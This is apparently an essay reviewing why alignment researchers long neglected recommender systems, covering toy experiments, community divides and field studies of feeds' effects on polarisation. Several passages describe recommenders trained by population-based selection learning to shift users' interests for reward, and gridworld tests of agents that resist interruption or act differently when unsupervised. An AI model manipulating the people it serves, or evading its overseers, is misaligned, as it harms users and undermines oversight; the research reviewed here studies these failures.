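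The researchers also built a toy news recommender. Showing a type of article made a user more interested in it, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users shifted faster too, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This suggests that a system has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive, which gives some support to the view that researchers can learn little from weak recommenders.

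Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed the environment so that recommendations would change users. Their experiment shows that a training method can increase this change, but not how much recommendations change real people.

The result also supports Russell's remark that A/B tests might reward a simple algorithm for changing people. Population-based training works much like an A/B test in which each version keeps its own users, but with far more selection. The toy recommender had 20 learners and a round of selection every 10 steps, whereas a company might compare a few versions for several days or weeks. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures in the experiments, so ordinary A/B testing probably has a much weaker effect.

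The researchers proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moved learners between copies of the environment so that if one made a sacrifice, another would get the benefit. A company could do something similar by moving users between versions during a test. Context swapping reduced failures in the simple tests to nearly normal levels but did not work well in the toy news recommender.

A recommender can also change people when nothing in its training or selection favours doing so. In the DeepMind paper *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modelled a single user whose interest in each item is a number that can rise or fall without limit. They proved that, under mild conditions, if the system keeps showing an item, the user's interest in it will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it started. The conditions are roughly that interest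 has some chance of rising further when it is high and of falling further when it is low.

The simulation had 100 items, and the recommender showed five at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item by at most 0.01, and ignoring the item moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. If clicks raise interest in an item by 0.01, a user with an interest level of 1 clicks on it 73% of the time, so each showing raises interest by about 0.005 on average. The higher interest makes the next click more likely, and eventually the user clicks almost every time.

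Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders. The one that changed the user fastest had information on which items' appeal would grow most with each click, and always showed those items. The second fastest had perfect information about the user's current interests and showed the user's favourites. It was entirely myopic, and it is also what an engineer trying to predict clicks accurately would hope to build. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn the user's interests by trying items out, were slower. All four soon narrowed the user's interests to about five items. The fifth recommender, which chose items at random, also caused some drift, but much more slowly.

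They found two good remedies: showing some items at random, and continually adding new items at a steady rate or faster. Large platforms add new items constantly, so they may already have some of this protection. However, the model's items represent categories as much as individual videos, and platforms add new categories much less often. The paper also notes that user interests are hidden, so anyone testing the theory would need a good proxy for them. Field experiments would also be needed to find out whether real people respond like the simulated user.

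These results make it hard to dismiss recommenders as too simple to cause the problem Russell described, but they weaken Shah's objection less. A feedback loop that engineers can slow by adding new videos is very different from an agent that deliberately works around its overseers, and someone worried mainly about the agent could accept every result in both papers. The prisoner's dilemma experiments are the most relevant to that worry, because in them training produced behaviour that the designers had tried to rule out.

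### The weaker systems that researchers did study

Weakness alone cannot explain why alignment researchers chose other systems, because they often ran tests on simpler ones, such as agents that moved around tiny mazes or played Atari games. YouTube's recommender, by comparison, served about a billion users and chose from about 100 million videos. Most of the simpler agents also learned by repeating what had worked, so they would fail Shah's test of making plans in new situations.

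The best defence of the mazes is that they had the right structure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of them to isolate particular problems, such as whether an agent lets people interrupt it, avoids side effects, or behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Each maze gives the agent a reward and separately scores its behaviour on a performance measure hidden from the agent. An agent that collects a high reward by doing the wrong thing gets a low score, so researchers can see exactly where reward and performance diverge.

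Mazes and Atari games have a true score that researchers can use to notice failures. A real recommender has no such score, because engineers can count clicks but don't know what users would want on reflection. To notice a failure on a news feed, researchers would need surveys, which have their own problems.

This justifies working with toy systems, but not leaving recommenders out of them. Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is as simple as any maze, has an equally clear right answer, and tests a problem they illustrated with content recommendation. Leike worked on both projects, so at least one of the researchers who built the mazes thought recommenders had a structure worth studying, and the maze researchers could have studied it with similar tools in 2017.

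### Closed data and missing simulators

Experiments on real recommenders were much harder for outsiders to run, because the companies controlled the systems and the data. Public datasets were a poor substitute. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019) explains that a fixed record of past ratings, such as the widely used MovieLens 1M, is hard to use to predict how people would respond over time to a very different recommender. The record omits many of the things that influenced people's choices. To learn whether a recommender changes its users, a researcher needs to vary the recommendations and observe how users respond.

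Researchers who work on robots and games can usually run millions of trials easily in a simulator. People who worked on recommenders seldom had one, even at the largest companies. At Facebook, Gauci and colleagues noted that access to a simulator was rare in applied work, and that collecting new data and retraining could take days or weeks. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues called it "non-viable" to simulate realistic recommendation data because user behaviour was too complex. YouTube therefore had to show a new recommendation to a real person to learn about it.

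Simulators for testing reinforcement learning on recommendations became more available just as the period of neglect was ending. *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022) lists several, including RecoGym, the earliest, from 2018, and PyRecGym and RecSim from 2019. Google publicly released RecSim, which had grown out of the SlateQ work, in November 2019. Mladenov and Hsu described the lack of general-purpose simulators as a major obstacle to using reinforcement learning in recommenders, and hoped RecSim would let academics and companies work together without revealing users' data.

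Anyone setting up a simulation in RecSim had to specify how people's interests change after they see something, which is the main unknown for alignment purposes. RecSim's developers said that reproducing every element of user behaviour was not an explicit goal. By 2021 they were concentrating on the gap between simulated and real users, according to *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021), which introduced a successor. *T-RECS* (2021) reported that researchers had turned to simulation partly because companies kept the real systems to themselves, and that most simulation studies still required researchers to build their own software.

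Access to real users remains a problem in 2026. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on YouTube's method, but its system still has to learn from old records because it cannot interact with users during training. Simulators have become more convenient, though. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) includes a platform that lets researchers swap datasets and recommendation models without rebuilding the rest.

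Lack of access can explain why alignment researchers ran no experiments on YouTube, but not why they built so few toy models. Jiang and colleagues built their simulation without company data, using a simple formula to represent the user and some standard algorithms, one of which dates from 1933.

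## The explanation from community boundaries: AI ethics and politics

Alignment researchers may also have avoided recommender systems because another field seemed to be responsible for them. By the late 2010s, a separate group, usually called AI ethics, was studying the harm done by existing AI systems, and the two groups often distrusted each other. News feeds also became a partisan subject after the US election of November 2016, as people argued over Facebook's role in the result. On this account, alignment researchers who wrote about feeds risked disputes with AI ethicists and disputes about politics, which they could avoid by writing about robots instead.

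### The near-term and long-term divide

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) divided AI experts into "presentists", who wanted attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted it to go to AI that might one day transform the world. Baum admitted that this was a generalisation, since some people wanted both. He traced the presentists to the AI winter, a slump in which most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems after early predictions of human-level machines had failed. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warnings from celebrities later brought the futurists new attention, which the presentists resented.

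Some presentists bluntly dismissed concerns about future AI. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that worrying about superintelligent machines was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another AI researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention, and Stuart Russell co-wrote a reply.

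Baum attributed part of this hostility to the professional standards of computer science. Most AI researchers judged work by its intellectual merit, and nobody could test a claim about a machine that did not exist. Some feared for the field's reputation, which had already suffered from cycles of hype and disappointment.

Futurists could be just as dismissive. Someone who values future lives as much as present ones, and expects far more of them, will judge a problem mainly by its effects on the distant future. Crawford had objected to software that led to harsher sentences for African Americans. Baum pointed out that a futurist might ignore even this if it made little difference in the long run. He found it ironic that the principle of equality could lead one person to fight racial bias and another to ignore it.

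In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers", one concerned with problems such as privacy and algorithmic bias and the other with the risks of superhuman AI. They called this divide a mistake and argued that people who cared about the long term should look at present problems too, because the policies and collaborations people set up now could affect what happens later. Vendrov and Nixon made a similar case for recommenders four months afterwards.

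In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The last column of this table applies those questions to Russell's claim that feeds push users towards political extremes.

| Question | Typical "near-term" issue | Typical "long-term" issue | Russell's claim about feeds |
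|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced is the AI? | It exists, or soon will | Far beyond today's | It exists |
| When do the effects arrive? | Now or soon | Far in the future | Now, and perhaps for decades |
| How certain are they? | Fairly certain | Speculative | Speculative |
| How extreme are they? | Any size | Very large | Very large, if Russell was right |

The software in Russell's claim was too simple for people who worried about advanced AI, and its alleged effects were too speculative for people who wanted well-understood problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers might, for this sort of reason, neglect the long-term effects of current systems, such as algorithms that make inequality permanent. They placed most of their own research in this gap between the two groups because others had neglected it.

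It is also doubtful that AI ethics treated recommenders as part of its field, so both groups seem to have neglected them. Baum's examples of near-term issues were discrimination, unemployment, military uses, medical AI and self-driving cars. Prunkl and Whittlestone listed privacy, biased algorithms, accidents with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Neither list includes recommender systems. Crawford came closest, complaining about systems that shape how companies categorise people and advertise to them. Media scholars and the companies themselves were studying feeds, but an alignment researcher who followed the debate between the two camps would have had little reason to think that ethicists were working on recommenders.

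### Separate money, people and words

The two camps could also have stayed apart without any ill will. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (January 2018), the alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna concluded that near-term and long-term work mostly did not compete, and described their funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors such as Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk cared about advanced AI, and she thought they would be unlikely to pay for safety work that did not generalise to it. An applicant seeking their money for work on recommenders would therefore have had to show that the results would carry over. The Future of Life Institute's first grants were a partial exception, since some went to work on the economic and legal effects of current AI.

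Krakovna also thought the problems attracted different kinds of people. Someone who cared most about social justice would probably work on algorithmic bias, while someone who cared most about the long-term future would work on superintelligence. A student with either interest could finish a degree, win a first grant and attend several conferences without meeting anyone who worked on news feeds. Some conferences brought the two groups together. Prunkl and Whittlestone presented their paper at one on AI, ethics and society in New York in February 2020, but by then the neglect had ended.

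The groups did not share a vocabulary either. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, used "AI safety" for everything from privacy and biased algorithms to superintelligence. Everitt and colleagues called their subject "AGI safety". The meaning of "alignment" was also narrowing, at least in Christiano's writing.

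People who tried to improve recommenders mostly used words other than "alignment" for their work. Company teams that removed posts for breaking the rules called it "integrity", and academics who studied how a system treats different groups called it "fairness". One commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's proposal pointed out that a growing field was already trying to make rankings fair to the people in them, such as job applicants. That work is arguably a form of alignment, but a search for the word would have missed it. Hoang remarked in a February 2020 forum comment that most scientists who studied recommenders, inside and outside the companies, did not even know what "alignment" was.

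The quarrel over names later became much more bitter. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, accused effective altruists of driving a race to build harmful systems while claiming to make AI safe. In the forum post *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a sympathetic effective altruist regretted that people who should have been natural allies had such contempt for the movement. Both pieces date from after 2020, so they are poor evidence of why alignment researchers rarely studied recommender systems before then.

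### Reasons to keep a distance

Alignment researchers could have had good reasons to stay out of arguments about recommender systems. Their field was tiny and had spent years persuading people that its problem was real. If "alignment" had come to cover every complaint about technology companies, the few people working on general agents might have lost the attention and money they had recently won. The discussion could also have moved from how to make a system pursue any chosen goal to who should choose the goal.

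In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (2021), the alignment researcher Andrew Critch recalled telling other graduate students, around 2010 to 2013, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They often asked in reply who would get to decide how safe it should be, or whose values it would serve. These questions nearly always drew the conversation away from the danger, and Critch became resistant to people who asked them. By 2015 he had come to think the questions mattered, but he then met the same resistance from his colleagues.

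Critch also reported that influential people in the rationality community, a movement that overlaps heavily with alignment research, had deliberately avoided the subject of competing interests, as he sometimes had himself. They feared that companies and governments might fight over powerful AI if they started worrying about whose values it would serve. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who recalled having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever someone asked "Friendly to who?"

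A news feed raises that question immediately, while a cleaning robot in a thought experiment has one owner who wants a clean office. Critch thought that MIRI had sensibly started with the simplest case, one AI serving one person, but that its supporters then defended this framing for too long. If he was right, the habit would have made people less likely to study feeds even if none of them had ever thought about recommenders.

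Christiano disputed much of this in the comments. He thought alignment researchers did plenty of work on how conflicts play out. By his rough estimate, 10–20% of the work by effective altruists and rationalists concerned several AIs or several groups with different interests, compared with less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. He agreed that alignment researchers avoided trying to change who holds power, and said he had deliberately chosen to look for outcomes that benefit everyone instead. He added that outside the community, there was a lot of social pressure to turn discussions of alignment into arguments about who should have power.

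Christiano's comment is the best statement by a leading alignment researcher of the fear of dilution, though it dates from 2021 and does not mention recommenders. His earlier work also shows that the fear need not keep anyone from writing about recommenders. In 2016 he wrote about Facebook's feed and simply treated users' considered preferences as the goal.

Partisanship was a further risk. If alignment researchers had become known for arguing that Facebook's algorithm helped one party win, that party's supporters would have had a reason to distrust everything else the researchers said, including their claims about general agents. The field hoped to influence governments over several decades, and losing the trust of half the voters in its most important country would have made that harder.

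Yudkowsky had described how this happens in *Politics Is The Mind-Killer*, an essay of February 2007. He wrote that in a political argument, "arguments are soldiers", and people feel they must support every argument on their own side and attack every argument on the other. According to a later summary, he advised anyone who needed a political example for teaching rationality to take one from the distant past. The essay became a standard reference on LessWrong, the rationality community's main discussion site, where much alignment writing appeared. In 2021, Critch counted 32 posts with scores of at least 32 points that had cited it.

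Critch suspected that the essay led readers who doubted their own ability to stay calm to avoid politics, though he noted that it does not tell people to do so. He also suspected that over time the community attracted people who disliked the subject. At least five people he respected had told him that they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

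Russell's example is a poor choice by this standard because it involves fascists, communists and the future of the European Union. A writer who followed Yudkowsky's advice could still make the same point about clicks using a film recommender.

### What people said about their reasons

Nobody seems to have surveyed alignment researchers about why they did not work on recommenders, and no named researcher appears to have given politics as a reason before 2020. The little direct testimony that exists is mostly about something else.

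The main testimony comes from Hoang, who suggested in February 2020 that the contempt he had sometimes met for short-term agendas might have led effective altruists to neglect the alignment of present-day systems. He also found it annoying that even effective altruists talked so much about futuristic robots. He wrote only weeks after the period ended and was describing several years of experience, so his account covers the relevant years. But he was one person, he was promoting the work that he said others looked down on, and he gave no names or examples. He was also describing effective altruists in general, most of whom did not do alignment research.

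More importantly, researchers could look down on short-term work without being afraid of politics. In 2021, Hoang answered objections from people who did not see how a recommender could threaten humanity's existence, or who did not think YouTube's algorithm was intelligent. These objections concerned existential risk and capability, and people could have raised them about a recommender that showed no political content. Hoang replied with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goal is. He argued that anyone who accepted it should not judge a recommender's abilities by the simplicity of its task. He added that companies had spent much more money and computing power on recommenders than had gone into GPT-3, then the best-known language model.

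He was defending *Google's ethics is alarming*, a post with a video about two AI ethics researchers whose departures from Google were in dispute. Some readers who replied were wary of politics. One wrote that "hot-button topics like these" needed particular care with the facts, and thought the video had left too much out. Another called it sensationalist. Both criticised how he had made his case, but neither told him to drop the subject.

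The comments on Vendrov and Nixon's proposal support the same conclusion. Readers doubted the evidence of harm, the likely benefits and the need for more people, but none said the subject was too partisan to work on. Shah came closest to expressing distrust of AI ethics. He imagined a company opening its recommender to outside researchers, many of whom then find gender biases in it. The bad publicity forces the company to abandon the system, and users end up with no recommendations, because any replacement would also be biased by some measure. He offered this as one of several ways a well-meant change could go wrong, not as a reason to avoid the topic.

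People who avoid a subject are unlikely to comment on it, so a comment thread is a poor place to find them. Anyone who stayed away from recommenders for political reasons may have left no record of it. Another way to test the explanation is to ask what else would be true if politics had been the main deterrent.

### Elections and films

Alignment researchers paid more attention to recommenders after the 2016 election than before it, the opposite of what we would expect if the election had driven them away. MIRI's 2014 agenda and *Concrete Problems*, which came out in mid-2016, both left recommenders out. Christiano posted his proposal for Facebook's feed about three weeks after the vote, and he and Wei Dai then argued about monopolies and advertising revenue. Russell began using his far more political example in 2018.

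Interest kept growing as US politics became more bitter. In December 2020, a month after another disputed election, an effective altruist posted *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast*. The 80,000 Hours podcast had interviewed Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media, and its host had asked listeners to look into recommender alignment. Some people may still have kept quiet because of politics, but too few to stop the subject from spreading.

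Recommenders for films, music and shopping allow a more direct test, because few people have political arguments about which film Netflix suggests. If politics put alignment researchers off, they should have been more willing to work on these systems than on news feeds.

Film recommenders would have suited alignment researchers in other ways too. Vendrov and Nixon counted Netflix among their central examples, alongside Facebook and YouTube. They considered shopping sites less central because shoppers more often say what they are looking for. The MovieLens film ratings were public, and a viewer's rating is closer to a considered judgement than a click is. One commenter on the proposal remembered Netflix's move away from ratings, which alignment researchers could also have studied without discussing elections.

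Before 2020, alignment researchers wrote more about controversial recommender systems than about uncontroversial ones, such as those for books and music, which they hardly studied. In 2018, the non-profit Ought considered applying its method to book recommendations but never tested it on them. Leike and colleagues' remark was about choosing music. Christiano, however, wrote about Facebook, Russell about political extremism, and Krueger and colleagues about a simulated news site.

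This is strong evidence against politics as the main deterrent, but it does not show that politics had no effect. News feeds probably matter more to society than film recommendations, so their importance may have attracted some researchers while their politics deterred others. Neither can explain why researchers who only wanted a system to experiment on, and were content with Atari games, also ignored film recommendations.

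Critch suggested that the community came to consist of people who disliked politics. This is harder to test, because such people would never have had to decide against working on feeds. But a dislike of politics would not have given them a reason to avoid working on film recommendation.

The simpler explanation, that the groups trained, applied for funding and published separately, explains more. It predicts that alignment researchers would overlook every kind of recommender, both before and after the election, which they roughly did. It also fits the fact that nearly everyone told Hoang they had overlooked the subject, though people who had been avoiding it might say the same to be polite.

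Separation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the alignment researchers at Google Brain and DeepMind worked for the same parent company as YouTube's engineers. DeepMind published its paper on feedback loops in 2019, which shows that people could cross the boundary when they wanted to. Distrust may also have helped to keep the groups apart. Krakovna complained in 2018 that machine-learning researchers often dismissed long-term worries as a distraction, and called for an end to "status contests" between the two sides. She also asked for more people to work on the safety of current systems while considering whether their methods would scale to more advanced ones. Vendrov and Nixon proposed nearly the same approach for recommenders the following year.

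## Whether recommenders change the people who use them

Apart from spillover, most of the case for working on recommenders depends on how much they change people. Three claims about this need different evidence. The weakest is that ranking changes what people see and how they feel at the time. A stronger claim is that it causes lasting changes in their attitudes or preferences. Russell made the strongest claim, that recommenders change people because predictable people are easier to supply with things they will click on.

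### What researchers knew by 2019

In the best-known experiment, Facebook researchers hid some emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week in 2012, then counted the emotional words those users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, though the difference was only about one word in a thousand. Kramer et al., who published the results in 2014, called the effect emotional contagion. The result supports the modest claim that a feed can affect mood. It is weaker evidence about recommenders in ordinary use, because Facebook hid posts based on their emotional tone and was not trying to raise engagement.

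The argument about YouTube concerned lasting change in its users. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube's recommender promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of radicalization in 72 million comments on 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of podcasters and academics discussing contentious subjects such as race and IQ, the "alt-lite", who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them, and the openly white supremacist alt-right. They then checked whether people who had commented only on the milder channels later commented on alt-right ones.

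Many people who commented on the milder channels later commented on alt-right videos. Among people who in 2017 had commented only on the two milder groups, about 12% of those the researchers could track later commented on an alt-right video, compared with about 5% at most of people who had commented only on large media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder channels.

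These figures show that people moved, but not why. Someone whose views were hardening for other reasons would leave the same pattern of comments. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also collected more than two million recommendations in mid-2019 and simulated a user who follows five in a row at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, the simulated user came across an alt-right channel about 4% of the time when following recommended channels and about 0.05% of the time when following recommended videos. The researchers said they could make no bold claims about the recommender, partly because the recommendations they had collected were not personalised.

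Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion that December. They categorised 816 political channels, recorded what YouTube recommended alongside their videos, and found that it favoured mainstream media and cable news over radical channels. They also doubted that comments could reveal radicalisation. One popular video featuring the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments, and some people comment to provoke others. (The last point may not matter much. When Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 random comments, only five criticised the video.)

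Ledwich and Zaitsev's own study had a more serious problem, because they recorded the recommendations YouTube gives to an account that has never watched anything. McCann pointed out in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that their results apply only to users with no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought YouTube was unlikely to treat other users very differently. That is hard to accept, since the worry was that watching one extreme video leads to recommendations for more.

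Later studies did not fully settle the matter. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an experiment that accounted for personalisation on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme content. By contrast, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) reports on what Americans watched in 2020. The people who reached extremist channels were mostly resentful users who sought them out, and recommendations played little part. This is good evidence that the recommender did not commonly lead people to extremist content in 2020, though it may have behaved differently a few years earlier.

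*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that test accounts with no history probably understate radicalisation, while studies of real users cannot separate the algorithm's influence from the users' own choices. The study therefore trained its test accounts by having them watch videos first. This isolates what YouTube recommends but cannot show whether the recommendations change people's opinions, since test accounts have none. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) adds that platforms also influence what creators make, which audits of recommendations cannot measure.

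Vendrov and Nixon had written in May 2019, before either of the main YouTube studies, that recommenders damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and radicalised people. Shah later checked the four sources they linked to. He ignored two because they were news articles, which he considered "roughly uncorrelated with the truth". Another studied what users believed about Facebook's algorithm and, if anything, described people using Facebook to keep up their relationships. The last was about phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders when the cause could just as easily be email. He added that he was not convinced there was no problem, either.

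An author replied that they had come to hold this view over the past year and should have made their uncertainty clearer. This exchange led to the note that Vendrov and Nixon added in October 2021. Shah's question about email illustrates much of the difficulty. To show that a recommender caused an effect, researchers have to change the ranking while keeping the rest of the service the same, and in 2019 few people outside the companies could do that.

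### What people see, and what they say they want

Outsiders could study the effects of Twitter's ranking because users could choose between a ranked timeline and one that put the newest tweets first. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets each person would have seen in each timeline. They mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one. Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes.

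The table shows the differences between the ranked and chronological timelines, given in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers normally vary. A difference of 0.2 would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| What users judged | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
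| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

This comparison of the ranked and chronological timelines is the best evidence for the claim that recommenders change what people see and feel at the time. It takes account of whom people had chosen to follow, so that choice cannot explain the extra anger. Users preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline, so the ranking was not simply giving them what they wanted in politics. But the ranking did slightly better overall, and it made people happier as well as angrier, which critics of engagement-based ranking seldom mention.

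Milli and colleagues also tested something close to what Christiano had proposed in 2016. They picked the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had judged. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's choices, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new selection was also not significantly better than Twitter's in its effect on how readers felt about the two sides.

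So people may say they want less hostility and still want to see their opponents criticised, which means that asking users what they want may not also fix the effects on society. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. When a user liked several tweets equally, the researchers chose the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostility without hiding the other side. Their study was also a harsh test of asking users, since Twitter had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Users also gave only a quick "yes", "no" or "indifferent", which hardly shows what they would prefer on reflection.

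The gap between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want) seems to be common. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compared the quality of news that young adults said they wanted with the sources they engaged with. It found a gap in 34 of the 38 people who met the other criteria, though 38 paid volunteers is a small sample. The researchers excluded the other four from their interviews, so the interviews cannot show how common the gap is.

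This kind of gap does not show that a recommender has changed anyone. Long before news feeds existed, people read gossip while intending to read something better. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions immediately after each tweet and left open whether any of the effects last.

### Whether attitudes change

Researchers who study lasting effects usually measure affective polarisation, the difference between how people feel about their own party and the other one. They often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50 points.

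The largest effort took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta, the owner of both platforms, changed the feeds of consenting users. The results came out in 2023. In one experiment, Guess et al. replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. People saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but surveys over the following three months found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments, one that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared posts, neither of which made people less polarised.

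These results count against the idea that feeds change attitudes much, but at least two other explanations are possible. A chronological feed may be almost as divisive as the ranked one it replaced in the experiments. Or the ranking may have changed users' attitudes years earlier, and three months without it was too short to reverse that.

Piccardi et al. (2025) tested the first possibility with a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' feeds on X (formerly Twitter). After ten days, users' feelings had changed by 2.1 points on the thermometer. Because the extension worked without X's cooperation, it removed an obstacle that had kept outsiders from experimenting on real feeds.

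*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

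Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. They felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the change undid roughly two and a half years of growth. The change looks smaller on the full polarisation index, where it was 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 51st percentile.

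Only three of the study's ten main outcomes changed significantly. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, knowledge of the news or well-being. The polarisation result was significant at the usual 5% level, but with ten independent outcomes and no real effects, at least one would reach that level by chance about 40% of the time. The polarisation result is more believable because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and the effect is close to what Piccardi et al. found.

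The study has other limits. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, so the true effect of a better ranking could be larger. About 62% of participants leaned Democratic. The last survey took place while the extension was still running, so it shows that the effect lasted through months of treatment, but not that it would continue after participants returned to the normal feed.

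People with altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The increase on X was surprising, because an outsider's ranking should not raise time on a site if the company's ranking already maximised it. Some changes may therefore hurt companies less than Shah and others assumed, although users of the altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences overall.

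### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Testing the other possibility, that the ranking had already changed its users, requires people who have not been using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found some on X in the summer of 2023, when 24% of their participants were using the chronological feed. They randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished the study. Some participants therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

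Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched it on thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction, even though about three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment, which should have made an effect easier to detect.

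The researchers attribute this result to the algorithm changing whom people followed. It showed more posts by conservative activists and fewer by news organisations, and people who had switched it on became more likely to follow conservative accounts. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was about 60% higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw many of the same posts. If the same thing happens on Facebook, it would help explain why the chronological feed had no effect there in 2020.

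The researchers acknowledge that the difference may have another explanation, which is that people who go out of their way to choose a chronological feed may respond differently from everyone else to the same posts. Reweighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference, but it cannot account for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. The data on accounts are also more limited than the rest, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed.

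This experiment is the best evidence so far that recommenders have lasting effects on people. It also comes closest to showing a preference shift, since following an account is a decision about what to see in future. But people may have followed the new accounts because they hadn't come across them before, rather than because their tastes had changed. The experiment also found no effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation. Opinions moved in one direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, whereas Russell had expected people to drift towards whichever extreme was nearer. The researchers stress that the result may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, which would make it a poor guide to what engagement ranking does in general.

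Together, the field experiments suggest small effects on attitudes over weeks or months. Neither Stray and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on well-being, which gives little support to claims that feeds have made people's lives much worse. But neither study could have ruled out a loss as small as the one Vendrov and Nixon had assumed, only 1% of the value of time spent on recommenders.

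All of these experiments changed some people's feeds and left the rest of the platform unchanged, so they cannot measure what happens when politicians, journalists and other creators adapt to a ranking that rewards outrage. Milli et al. and Stray et al. both think this could matter more than the direct effects. Their suspicion is reasonable, and it is the main way Russell's larger political claims could still be right, but nobody has tested it by changing the ranking for a whole platform and comparing the results.

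### Whether recommenders make people predictable

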